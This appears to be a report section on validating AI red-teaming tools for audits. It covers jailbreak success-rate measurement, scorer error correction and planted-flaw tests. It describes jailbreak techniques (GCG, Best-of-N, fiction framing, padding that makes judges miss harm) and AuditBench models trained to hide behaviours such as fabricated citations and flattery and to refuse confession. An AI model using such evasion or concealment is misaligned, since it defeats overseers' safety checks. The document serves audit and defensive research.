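A tester can use Petri to find leads by running it overnight and reading the highest-scoring transcripts in the morning. A false lead wastes perhaps half an hour. A missed flaw does little harm as long as the tester still does everything they would have done without the tool. Petri simulates the results of the assistant's tool calls, so the tester should reproduce a leak on the real system before reporting it.

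The danger is that the tester starts to do less. If Petri finds no way to extract records and the tester moves on, the tool has replaced part of the manual testing, and the light checks are no longer enough. The FRC warns about a similar mistake, in which an auditor treats a tool's output as a conclusion when it was meant to inform their judgement. Testers can reduce the risk by writing their plan before they see Petri's results.

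When Petri is one of several lines of evidence, the auditor combines its results with human attacks and an inspection of the access controls that determine which records the assistant can fetch. Suppose a particular flaw has a 50% chance of being present, and Petri finds 70% of flaws of that kind and never reports one falsely. After a clean run, the chance that the flaw is present is about 23%. If human testers who would catch 80% of the flaws Petri misses also find nothing, the chance falls to about 6%. Together, Petri and the testers would miss 6% of such flaws (0.3 × 0.2), so Petri alone would have to find 94% to do as well.

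That calculation works only if the other line of evidence would catch the flaws that Petri misses. An inspection of access controls may be excellent evidence about leaked records, but it doesn't show whether the assistant gives dangerous financial advice. If only Petri tests for that, the report's conclusions about advice rest entirely on Petri, however many other lines of evidence the audit has. The auditor should therefore decide how much to rely on Petri separately for each kind of failure.

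Reading some of the low-scoring transcripts follows the PCAOB's approach to items the auditor didn't select. It can reveal leaks the judge missed. If it reveals several, the auditor should check the scorer before using any of its numbers.

Suppose an auditor has no time for manual testing and no access to a bank's controls, but the bank still wants a report saying that the auditor found no serious failure. The conclusion then rests entirely on the tool, so its detection rate matters a great deal, and a general reputation for finding problems isn't a substitute. The rate has to be measured on flaws like those the conclusion covers, in a system similar to the bank's. The auditor should also decide before the run what score counts as a failure, because afterward it would be easy to choose a threshold that leaves the results clean.

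Since garak's developers disclaim scientific validity for its results, an auditor who used garak this way would have to produce all of this evidence independently. Petri has some validation, but in the experiment with saboteur models, someone had to read transcripts to identify them all. This supports using Petri to find leads much more than relying on a summary that reports no problems. An auditor who can't meet the conditions for sole reliance can add another line of evidence or claim less in the report.

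In aviation, the team states the qualification level and the reasons for it in a plan it gives the regulator. An auditor could similarly record each tool's intended use in the audit plan. It would then be obvious if a tool that began as a source of leads ended up supporting the whole conclusion.

Auditors can also justify relying more on a tool over time. Pothon describes a team that qualifies a tool at TQL-5, keeps its other checks and records what they find. If some of those checks never detect an error, the team may argue for dropping them and qualifying the tool at TQL-4. The FRC notes that audit teams trying out a new AI tool often also carry out the alternative procedures in full. An auditor could run Petri alongside complete manual red-teaming for several audits and record every flaw that only one of them found. The record would be weaker evidence than it looked, though, if the testers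 tended to miss the same flaws as Petri.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Aircraft and car tools are mostly stable programs with written specifications. A code checker will normally give the same result each time it checks the same code for a forbidden command. Petri may expose a flaw in one run and miss it in the next because its auditor model took the conversation in a different direction. The requirement therefore has to be a detection rate over many runs, and a few runs prove less than they appear to. If a tool finds a planted flaw in ten runs out of ten, its true rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%, since a tool with that rate would find the flaw ten times in a row about one time in twenty.

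The lack of an agreed definition of failure is harder to fix. Programs that check code can be built to an existing coding standard, but red-teaming has no equivalent document, so the auditor has to write the definition. For the bank's assistant, the auditor must decide whether confirming that someone is a customer, without revealing any other details, counts as a leak. Two competent auditors might disagree, and a tool that passed validation under one definition could fail under the other. Validation results are therefore of little use to a second auditor without the definition used to produce them.

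Even the aircraft standard's basic comparison is hard to apply. The tool should give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces, but auditors often don't know how many flaws their human red-teamers would have found. A tool could match a weak manual process and still miss most of the important flaws. The FRC reasonably argues that auditors may accept a higher risk of faulty output if the overall risk is still lower than with the alternatives. This is a good argument for using an imperfect tool, but it doesn't justify a confident conclusion if all the alternatives were poor.

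Frequent changes to a tool add to the work of checking it. When the maker updates a code checker, a team can often trace which functions changed and retest those. A new version of the model behind Petri's attacks could behave differently anywhere, so the auditor has little basis for retesting only one part. Relying on a record built up with the old model would also be risky. A tool whose models change several times a year may never build up the kind of history that Pothon describes.

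The FRC treats certification as covering an AI tool in a particular use, and accepts that firms usually can't examine a language model's training data or internal logic. Firms can make up for this by testing the outputs more heavily, on ordinary cases, edge cases, a wide variety of other cases, and cases that target known weaknesses. An auditor could test a red-teaming tool in much the same way. But the FRC's worked examples are hypothetical, and when it reviewed the six firms in 2024, they were using generative AI only for things like chatbots and productivity aids. Auditors do not yet have a long record of relying on such tools for evidence.

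The older schemes are still a good guide to how much checking each use needs, but an auditor can't use them to establish that a given language-model tool has passed. In the FRC's contract example, auditors who doubt the tool can read some of the contracts it didn't select. Red-teaming doesn't allow the same check, because attacks the tool never sent leave no record to read.

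## Checking how the tool scores answers and computes its success rate

Attacks that the tool sent leave a record, so an auditor can check how the scorer labelled the responses. This check takes less work than most because it needs no new attacks and no further access to the target. People label a sample of the saved responses, and the auditor compares their labels with the scorer's to estimate the scorer's error rates. The auditor can then correct the attack success rate (ASR), or discard that rate if the scorer is too inaccurate.

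### Labelling a sample by hand

The labellers need written criteria before they see any responses, because "success" can mean several things. MLCommons, an industry consortium, could not always reproduce published success rates when it assembled the attacks for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). One reason was that some papers count any reply that isn't an outright refusal as a success, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require a reply that achieves the harmful goal. MLCommons now gives one score for whether a reply treats the harmful act as acceptable and another for whether it helps someone carry it out, since a reply can condemn an act and still give usable instructions.

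Good criteria also help auditors spot attack goals that were never harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A system that answers the other nine may be behaving properly, even if the scorer counts its answers as successful attacks.

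*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of the whole check. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tried to jailbreak leading models into helping with weapons and cyberattacks. Their scorer used a language model to rate each reply for compliance, relevance, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a success only if all three ratings were high enough. To test this scorer, team members labelled 600 replies by hand. They called a reply a jailbreak only if it gave specific, actionable guidance towards the attacker's original goal, and they ignored any disclaimers.

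The sample included replies that the scorer had not flagged. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed often, the team labelled 400 replies, about half of them flagged. They added 200 random replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely failed. The scorer flagged only 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Anyone who read only the flagged replies would have found few mistakes and might have concluded that the scorer was excellent.

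The errors also varied by subject. The scorer missed 33% of the jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. It wrongly flagged 7.6% of the harmless replies about chemical threats and less than 3% in every other area. An auditor should therefore compute the error rates separately for each target and each type of attack. Timm and colleagues split theirs by model and subject but left the mix of jailbreak techniques to chance.

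Labellers should not see the scorer's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendation systems, displayed the verdict on its labelling form, and it acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards the verdict.

It also helps to have two people label some of the same replies. Timm and colleagues did this for a fifth of their sample and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two careful people often disagree, the criteria probably need rewriting before anyone concludes that the scorer is wrong.

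The team then relabelled, again blind, every reply on which the first human label and the scorer disagreed. This can catch human mistakes, but it misses any reply that both the person and the scorer got wrong, so the final figures may slightly overstate the scorer's accuracy. An auditor could avoid this by also relabelling some of the replies on which the two agreed.

### Turning the labels into error rates

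A sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses is good for finding both kinds of error, but it doesn't look like the full run, so the auditor has to scale the results back up. Suppose a tool sends 1,000 attacks and its scorer flags 100 of the responses as failures. People then label 50 of the flagged responses and 50 of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
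| Responses in the run | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Responses that people labelled | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Real failures among those | 45 | 2 | 47 |
| Estimated real failures in the run | 90 | 36 | 126 |

The scorer's true positive rate was about 71%, although it flagged 45 of the 47 real failures in the sample (96%). The sample figure is too high because each unflagged response in the sample represents 18 in the run, while each flagged one represents only two. Scaling up gives about 126 real failures in the run, of which the scorer caught about 90. The true failure rate is therefore about 12.6%, compared with the 10% that the tool reported.

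The same caution applies to the 23.6% of jailbreaks that FAR.AI's scorer missed, since that figure comes from the 600 labelled replies. If most replies in the full run were unflagged, the scorer probably missed a larger share of the jailbreaks there.

Two misses are too few for a reliable estimate, and a sample with no misses would not prove that the scorer made none. If 6% of the unflagged responses were real failures, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. In this run, 6% would be more than 50 failures. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, describes an audit in which people overturned none of the scorer's negative verdicts, and it warns against concluding that the scorer never misses a failure.

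Many makers report only a scorer's *accuracy*, the share of all its labels that are right. This can hide poor performance when real failures are rare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers on the same human-labelled responses. In one of the two datasets, 73 of 330 responses were successful jailbreaks, so a scorer that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate. The scorer from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the responses it flagged were not successful jailbreaks.

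The best of the six, JADES, was 95.2% accurate and flagged 3.9% of the unsuccessful attempts as successful. It breaks a harmful request into parts and scores how well the response answers each one. JADES's developers built Mu's other dataset, but JADES also did best on this one, which came from the developers of a competing scorer.

### garak's default scorers

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the scorers in garak, 82% of which use rules such as keyword matching. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories three times against each of three models, from Mistral, Cohere and OpenAI, and collected about 23,000 responses. They scored each response twice, once with garak's default scorers and once with Grok 4.1, a language model given general instructions for deciding whether an attack had succeeded.

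The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the responses in six of them. The attacks and responses were identical, so the choice of scorer accounts for all of the difference.

Disagreement alone doesn't reveal which scorer is wrong. To find out, Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier labels. Judged against GPT-5.2, the default scorers were 72% accurate and Grok 4.1 was 89% accurate. The results varied widely between categories:

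| Attack category | Default scorer | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Do anything now" jailbreaks | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Writing malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Replaying training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Jailbreaks refined by a model (TAP) | 82.1% | 74.6% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 2% suggests that garak and GPT-5.2 applied nearly opposite definitions of success in that category. The auditor would have to read some responses and decide which definition suits the audit. Both scorers did poorly on controversial topics, which may mean that the category has no clear definition of success.

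The default scorers beat Grok 4.1 in four of the 22 categories, so replacing every default scorer is not the best policy. Overall accuracy peaked at 89.9% after Erez and colleagues had replaced 17 scorers. Replacing every scorer added only $5.25 to the cost of a scan, so cost is seldom a good reason to keep a bad one.

The 72% and the 89% both depend on labels from GPT-5.2, which is itself a language model. To check them, Erez labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. This is enough to support the large gaps in the table, but the sample has only about eight responses per category. GPT-5.2 wrongly called attacks successful more often than it wrongly called them unsuccessful (ten errors against four). Grok 4.1's score may also be somewhat too high, because two language models can make the same mistakes.

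In 2024, Brokman and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, used human labels throughout. They too found that scorers built on language models were more reliable than garak's.

garak's maintainers have since added a way to measure its detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes results for each detector that include *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are real failures, and a sample file dated January 2026 covers 38 detectors. An auditor can use such figures to spot weak detectors early. They are no substitute for labelling responses from the system under audit, because a scorer's error rates can change a great deal from one set of responses to another.

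### Why one scorer can look good or useless

The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tests four safety judges on responses from four open-weight (downloadable) models under several kinds of attack. On 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, the judges did little better than chance. One of them, the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, correctly judged only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests.

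To save effort, however, the researchers labelled only the responses that a different judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to score, and left a set of doubtful cases that was harder to score than an ordinary set of responses. Suppose a run produces 800 obvious refusals and 200 doubtful responses. A judge that scores every refusal and 55% of the doubtful responses correctly is 91% accurate overall. A maker could truthfully advertise that 91%, even though the ASR depends mainly on the 200 doubtful responses.

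The filter also doesn't measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but can't add missed successes, so the correction can only lower the rates.

The study gives the number of human labels as 6,642 in one place and 6,442 in another. It also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which is the wrong way round. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless. None of the targets was a leading commercial model, and the smallest had only about a billion parameters. The study is good evidence that judges struggle with doubtful responses from models like these, but it doesn't show how accurate the judges would be on a complete run against a current commercial system.

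The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier depends so heavily on the responses it judges that a published figure is a poor guide to how it will do in a particular audit. It was 88.3% accurate on the one of Mu's datasets that includes refusals, and 83% accurate on 100 responses that Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used in *Know Thy Judge*. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it scored 45% on plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and at most 58% on plain requests to a larger Gemma model.

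Even the style of a response can change how a judge scores it. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. A person who labelled the new versions gave almost exactly the same labels as before. But when the harmful responses were written as stories, HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of them, up from 12%. Among other judges, the share missed rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer but raised more false alarms. The rise from 12% to 36% is only 12 of the 50 harmful responses, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

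Many jailbreaks ask the target to role-play or write fiction. A scorer that overlooks harm in stories would make those attacks look unsuccessful, which is a strong reason to compute error rates for each type of attack. Padding can cause a scorer to miss more harmful responses than a change of style does. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after the harmful responses, WildGuard, previously the most accurate of the four scorers, missed every harmful response.

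### Correcting the success rate

Once the auditor knows the error rates, correcting the ASR takes a little algebra. Let *a* be the true success rate of the attacks, and let TPR and FPR be the scorer's true and false positive rates. Chouldechova and colleagues add the real successes that the scorer flags to the harmless responses that it wrongly flags, which gives the ASR that the tool will report on average:

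expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

They give an example of two systems that are equally unsafe. Attacks succeed against each of them half the time, so *a* is 0.5, and the scorer is 80% accurate on both. The tool nevertheless reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. The following error rates produce those results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
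| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Scorer's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reported ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The computed success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system B. An auditor who relied on these figures would report that B is less safe, even though the systems differ only in how the scorer handles their responses.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. Jailbreaks that add gibberish to a prompt may cause a similar problem, because they can produce confused replies that some judges count as successes.

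The problem also affects scores that rank a system against others. garak compares a target's pass rate with the rates of a set of reference models. If its detector works better on the reference models than on the target, the target's relative score will be wrong.

To recover the true rate, the auditor rearranges the formula:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. For system B, it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), which is also 0.5. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language models that grade answers.

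Scorer error can also be a reason to hold a figure back. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* gives each system an overall grade but withholds its results by type of harm, partly because the scorer's error rate was still above target.

### When the correction fails

The formula works only when the error rates match the system being tested. Suppose the auditor labelled responses from system A only and used its error rates for both systems. System B's corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, although its true rate is 50%. Averaging the two systems' error rates would give corrected rates of 38% for A and 62% for B, widening a false gap of 14 percentage points to 23.

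Lee and colleagues argue that the correction still works when the mix of responses changes, so an auditor can label a sample in which successes are more common than in the full run. This is true as long as the scorer's errors depend only on whether a response is really a success. If they also depend on which model wrote the response, the argument no longer holds, and an auditor can't reuse error rates from another target without checking them.

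*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to correct a judge's scores with the same error rates for different models, though it uses exam questions instead of attacks. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was about 5 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but correcting one judge's scores with shared error rates put Gemma 3 33 points behind. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the difference, ran from 49 to 19 points behind, so it wrongly excluded any lead for Gemma 3.

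The correction also becomes unreliable when the TPR is close to the FPR. The judge's flags then carry little information, and the formula divides by the difference between the two rates, which is close to zero. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, each percentage point of error in the reported ASR moves the corrected rate by ten points. If the judge performs at chance, the two rates are equal, so its flags carry no information and the corrected rate can't be computed. In the biology case, the judge's TPR and FPR differed by only 0.09 for Gemma 3. Giving each model its own error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

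Correcting a rate with too few labels can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the correction for one film catalogue relied on only three labels of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but an auditor could miss an error that produced a plausible rate such as 20%.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the human labels. For system B, labelling 100 real failures and 100 harmless responses would put the corrected rate at 50%, plus or minus about 9 percentage points, even if the tool had scored a million responses. Halving that margin would take about four times as many labels. When few attacks succeed, most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR, so it helps to label more of the harmless responses.

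Another method, PPI++, starts from the failure rate that people found in a labelled sample of the target's own responses and uses the scorer only to refine it. If the scorer is poor, the method relies mostly on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology case, this correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 5. PPI++ needs fresh labels for each target, but an auditor who checks error rates properly will have to collect them anyway.

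An auditor should discard the ASR if the corrected interval is too wide to support the conclusion, or if nobody can label responses from the system under audit. The attacks may still be useful, since the auditor can rescore the saved responses with a better scorer and test that scorer in the same way. It takes less work to have people label a random sample and use the failure rate from their labels directly. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when the error rates look bad, and warns against choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

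### One try or many

Even if the scorer makes no mistakes, an attack success rate (ASR) can mislead an auditor who doesn't know how many tries each attack goal received. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an earlier comparison of two ways to jailbreak a Llama 2 model. GCG, which adds computer-optimised text to the prompt, succeeded on 31% of the goals. *Generation exploitation*, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, succeeded on 89%. But GCG got one reply per goal, while generation exploitation got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising one.

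If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. An attack that rarely works on a single try would therefore appear to succeed almost every time. The 31% is an estimate of how often a single reply is harmful, while the 89% is an estimate of how often at least one of several hundred replies is harmful, so the difference between them doesn't show which method is better.

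When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with generation exploitation, the success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20% under nearly all the settings. The rate for the best of 49 replies rose as the settings made the replies more random. They also sent the plain harmful requests from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in that study had reached 88%, although the two studies' judges were not identical. Repeated attempts may therefore explain much of the success credited to clever attacks.

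As with garak's per-reply and per-prompt rates, both ways of counting are legitimate, and the choice depends on whether the audit is about ordinary use or a determined attacker. The auditor should make that choice before the run and give every system the same number of tries. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once is about 5% with garak's default of five tries per prompt and 63% with 100 tries.

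Extra tries also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a system never fails, but the scorer wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If those errors are independent, a tool that makes 392 tries per goal would report success on 98% of the goals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack called Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks and the lowest after the correction for precision.

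To fix this, an auditor needs a labelled sample of attack goals, with a person deciding whether any of the responses to each goal was a real failure. Putting the error rates for single responses into the formula won't work, because the tool's verdict now covers a whole set of responses. Labelling may be quick for goals that the tool reports as achieved, since the person can stop at the first flagged response that is a real failure. For the other goals, someone has to read at least a sample of the unflagged responses. The tool therefore needs to save every response, because an auditor who has only the highest-scoring one for each goal can't look for misses or work out the single-try rate.

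## Measuring how many flaws the tool misses

Even a perfect scorer can only evaluate the attacks the tool sent. If an assistant reveals customer records to anyone who asks in Portuguese, and the tool writes only in English, the saved responses won't show the problem. To estimate how often the tool misses flaws, the auditor has to run it on systems whose flaws are already known.

False alarms get attention because someone has to read each one. A miss causes the tool's user no trouble until somebody else finds the flaw, possibly long after the audit. Research on static analysis, which examines code without running it, has had the same imbalance. *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (Habib and Pradel, 2018) observes that most work on these tools focuses on whether they find bugs at all and how many false positives they report, and often neglects how many of all the real bugs they find.

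### Fourteen out of twenty

To estimate how many flaws someone else's tool would miss in a company's assistant, an auditor can make test copies of the assistant and plant one flaw in each. One flaw might be an instruction that lets the assistant read out a customer's order history to anyone who gives that customer's name. Before running the tool, the auditor confirms by hand that at least one input triggers each flaw, since no tool can find a flaw that no input triggers.

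The auditor also writes down what will count as finding a planted flaw. The tool must flag at least one conversation, and a person who reads it must agree that it shows the planted flaw and not some other problem. A colleague who doesn't know the flaws then runs the tool with the settings planned for the audit.

The tool finds 14 of the 20 planted flaws, so its detection rate is 70%. With so few flaws, luck matters a great deal, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The tool may therefore miss anything from about one flaw in seven to slightly more than half. (This is the Wilson interval. If the tool finds a share *p* of *n* flaws, the limits are [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.)

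Planting more flaws would narrow the interval, but slowly. If the tool found 56 of 80, the detection rate would still be 70% and the interval would be about 59% to 79%. Results for a single type of flaw are much less certain. A tool that finds all five planted flaws of one type could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 57% for that type.

Repeated runs raise the chance that the tool finds a flaw at least once, so the auditor should allow the same number of runs in the test as in the audit. Sixteen runs on each of 20 flaws give 320 results, but these cover only 20 flaws, so the auditor should calculate the confidence interval with a sample size of 20.

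The interval accounts only for chance in which flaws ended up among the 20. It is valid only if those 20 are a fair sample of the flaws that matter to the audit, and the record of static analysis gives good reason to doubt that they are.

### What static analysis tools miss

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts the programs used to test static analysers into three kinds. Each has a rough equivalent in AI:

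| Kind of test | In software | In AI | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | A program written as a test case | A toy chatbot built to be weak | Usually much simpler than a real system |
| Injected | A real program with a weakness added | The assistant under audit, with a flaw added | The flaw may not resemble a natural one |
| Production | A real program with known weaknesses | An old version of the assistant, with a flaw that its developer later fixed | Few examples, and other flaws may be unknown |

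An ideal set of tests would be large enough for statistics, contain only flaws whose locations are known, and resemble real software. According to *Evaluating Bug Finders* (Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, 2015), no test set has all three properties, so evaluators have to combine sets that each have two.

Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, used real programs. They ran five free analysers and one commercial one on 27 software projects that contained 192 documented vulnerabilities. The commercial tool did best, but how well it did depended on what counted as a find:

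| What counted as a find | Missed by the best single tool | Extra vulnerabilities found by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning on at least one affected function | 47% | 34 |
| The right type of warning on at least one affected function | 70% | 24 |
| Any warning on every affected function | 64% | 30 |
| The right type of warning on every affected function | 80% | 21 |

The best combinations of tools still missed between 30% and 69% of the vulnerabilities. They also flagged about 15 percentage points more of the functions, which meant roughly 8,000 extra functions to read in code where only 223 contained a known vulnerability. (The paper's summary describes the gain from combining tools as 21 to 34 percentage points, but those are the numbers of vulnerabilities in the table. The gain was 11 to 17 points.)

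CodeQL, a free tool, ran for more than two weeks on one group of programs without producing results. Lipp and colleagues counted all 59 vulnerabilities in those programs as misses. This seems right, since a tool that doesn't finish is no use to an auditor, but it means a detection rate can be low for reasons unrelated to how well the tool recognises flaws.

The same tools score much higher on synthetic bugs. Lipp and colleagues cite earlier evaluations with detection rates of around 80%, including an average of 79% for Infer, a free analyser from Meta. The Infer evaluation used four categories of bug from Juliet, a large public collection of small test programs. No free tool found more than about 30% of the 192 real vulnerabilities, even under the most generous rule. Lipp and colleagues had to use a 2018 version of Infer, which may account for some of the difference, but probably not most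 of it.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi (2015), in *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities*, tested three commercial tools on synthetic test cases and real programs. On more than 21,000 Juliet tests in C and C++, the tools found 25%, 32% and 59% of the flaws. The tool that found 59% flagged only one of 12 known flaws in two real C programs. It gave the same warning about the corrected version of the program containing that flaw, so it had probably not detected the flaw.

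In their Java results, one tool found 14% of the flaws in the synthetic tests and 7 of 32 flaws (22%) in a real program, so in this case the synthetic tests made it look worse. But its synthetic score rises to 49% if each type of weakness counts equally, regardless of how many tests cover it. An auditor who plants flaws of several types should report a rate for each type, because an overall average depends on how many flaws of each type are in the test.

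The lowest detection rate comes from Habib and Pradel, who ran three popular tools on 594 bugs from 15 Java projects. The bugs were of all kinds, and many had nothing to do with security. Together, the tools found 27, or less than 5%. An earlier scoring method had produced rates between 50% and 95% because it counted a bug as found if a tool gave any warning on a line that programmers later changed to fix it. One tool had flagged up to 57% of all lines, so it was bound to flag many of the changed lines by chance.

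Habib and Pradel used software to narrow 5,247 warnings down to 153 possible matches, which they read by hand. One was a warning about a missing label on a line where the actual bug was a missing check on a number. An auditor can make the same kind of false match by crediting a red-teaming tool with finding a flaw just because it reported something about the test copy that contained the flaw.

Habib and Pradel also looked at a random sample of 20 missed bugs and found that 14 were specific to the application, such as a special case the programmer forgot. A general-purpose tool has no information about what a particular application should do. A red-teaming tool would likewise lack a bank's policy on what one holder of a joint account may learn about the other, unless the auditor supplied it.

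### Easy plants flatter the tool

NIST has also put planted bugs next to natural ones in the same program. For Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, eleven static analysers examined a version of Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic. It contained 49 bugs that had been there all along and 26 that NIST had added. Three of the tools found none of the bugs. The other eight did as follows:

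| Tool | Planted bugs found | Existing bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| F | 42% | 2% |
| E | 35% | 6% |
| H | 35% | 6% |
| C | 31% | 18% |
| D | 31% | 10% |
| G | 31% | 0% |
| B | 19% | 16% |
| K | 12% | 10% |

On average, these tools found 29% of the planted bugs and 9% of the existing ones. Their scores on planted bugs also ranked them in the wrong order. An auditor who chose by those scores would have picked F, which found one of the 49 existing bugs, and rejected B, which found eight.

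The difficulty of the bugs explains much of this, because most of the planted bugs were too easy or too hard. NIST's analysts rated 41 of the 49 existing bugs as medium or high in complexity. Of the 26 planted bugs, they rated ten as low and ten as extreme. Nine of the extreme ones followed a single pattern that a tool could hardly detect without running the program.

The same thing could easily happen with the 20 planted flaws in the assistant. If 15 of them are easy, a tool that finds 90% of easy flaws and 10% of hard ones will find 14 on average. If only a quarter of the flaws in real assistants are easy, the tool's true detection rate is 30%, well below the 48% to 85% interval. Planting 200 flaws in the same proportions would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near 70%.

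Toolmakers have an incentive to publish results on easy tests, and few readers can tell when a test is easy. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed the papers behind 246 static analysers for security. Most of the evaluations used benchmarks that the researchers had assembled themselves, often with fewer than 20 systems, and 147 of the papers discussed no limitations. An auditor who is offered a detection rate should ask who made the flaws, how they made them, and whether the toolmaker had already used them to improve the tool.

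### Models with implanted behaviours

Researchers can plant a flaw in an AI system simply by changing its instructions or removing a filter. To plant one in the model itself, they usually train the model to misbehave. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of such models so far. It contains 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one copy makes up citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

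Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 sample conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour without demonstrating it. The models tended to admit their behaviours when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, using a weaker method for half the models and a stronger one for the rest. This gave four models for each of the 14 behaviours.

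An AI agent then investigated each model without knowing what to look for, and finished by making ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any of the guesses described the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. Averaged over the sets of tools, it succeeded in 51% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference in how they were planted more than halved the success rate.

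The best tool asks the model to continue pieces of text instead of answering questions. With it, the agent succeeded in 87% of attempts on the easiest group of models, but on the hardest group no tool improved on ordinary chatting by more than about two percentage points. The tool probably did so well on the easiest group because those models had learned their behaviour from documents, and continuing a text resembles that training. An auditor who had tested the tool only on such models would have concluded that it misses about one flaw in eight.

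The researchers had also refined their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training, which may have widened the gap a little. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an audit report with ten guesses about what might be wrong with a model would not be much use. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

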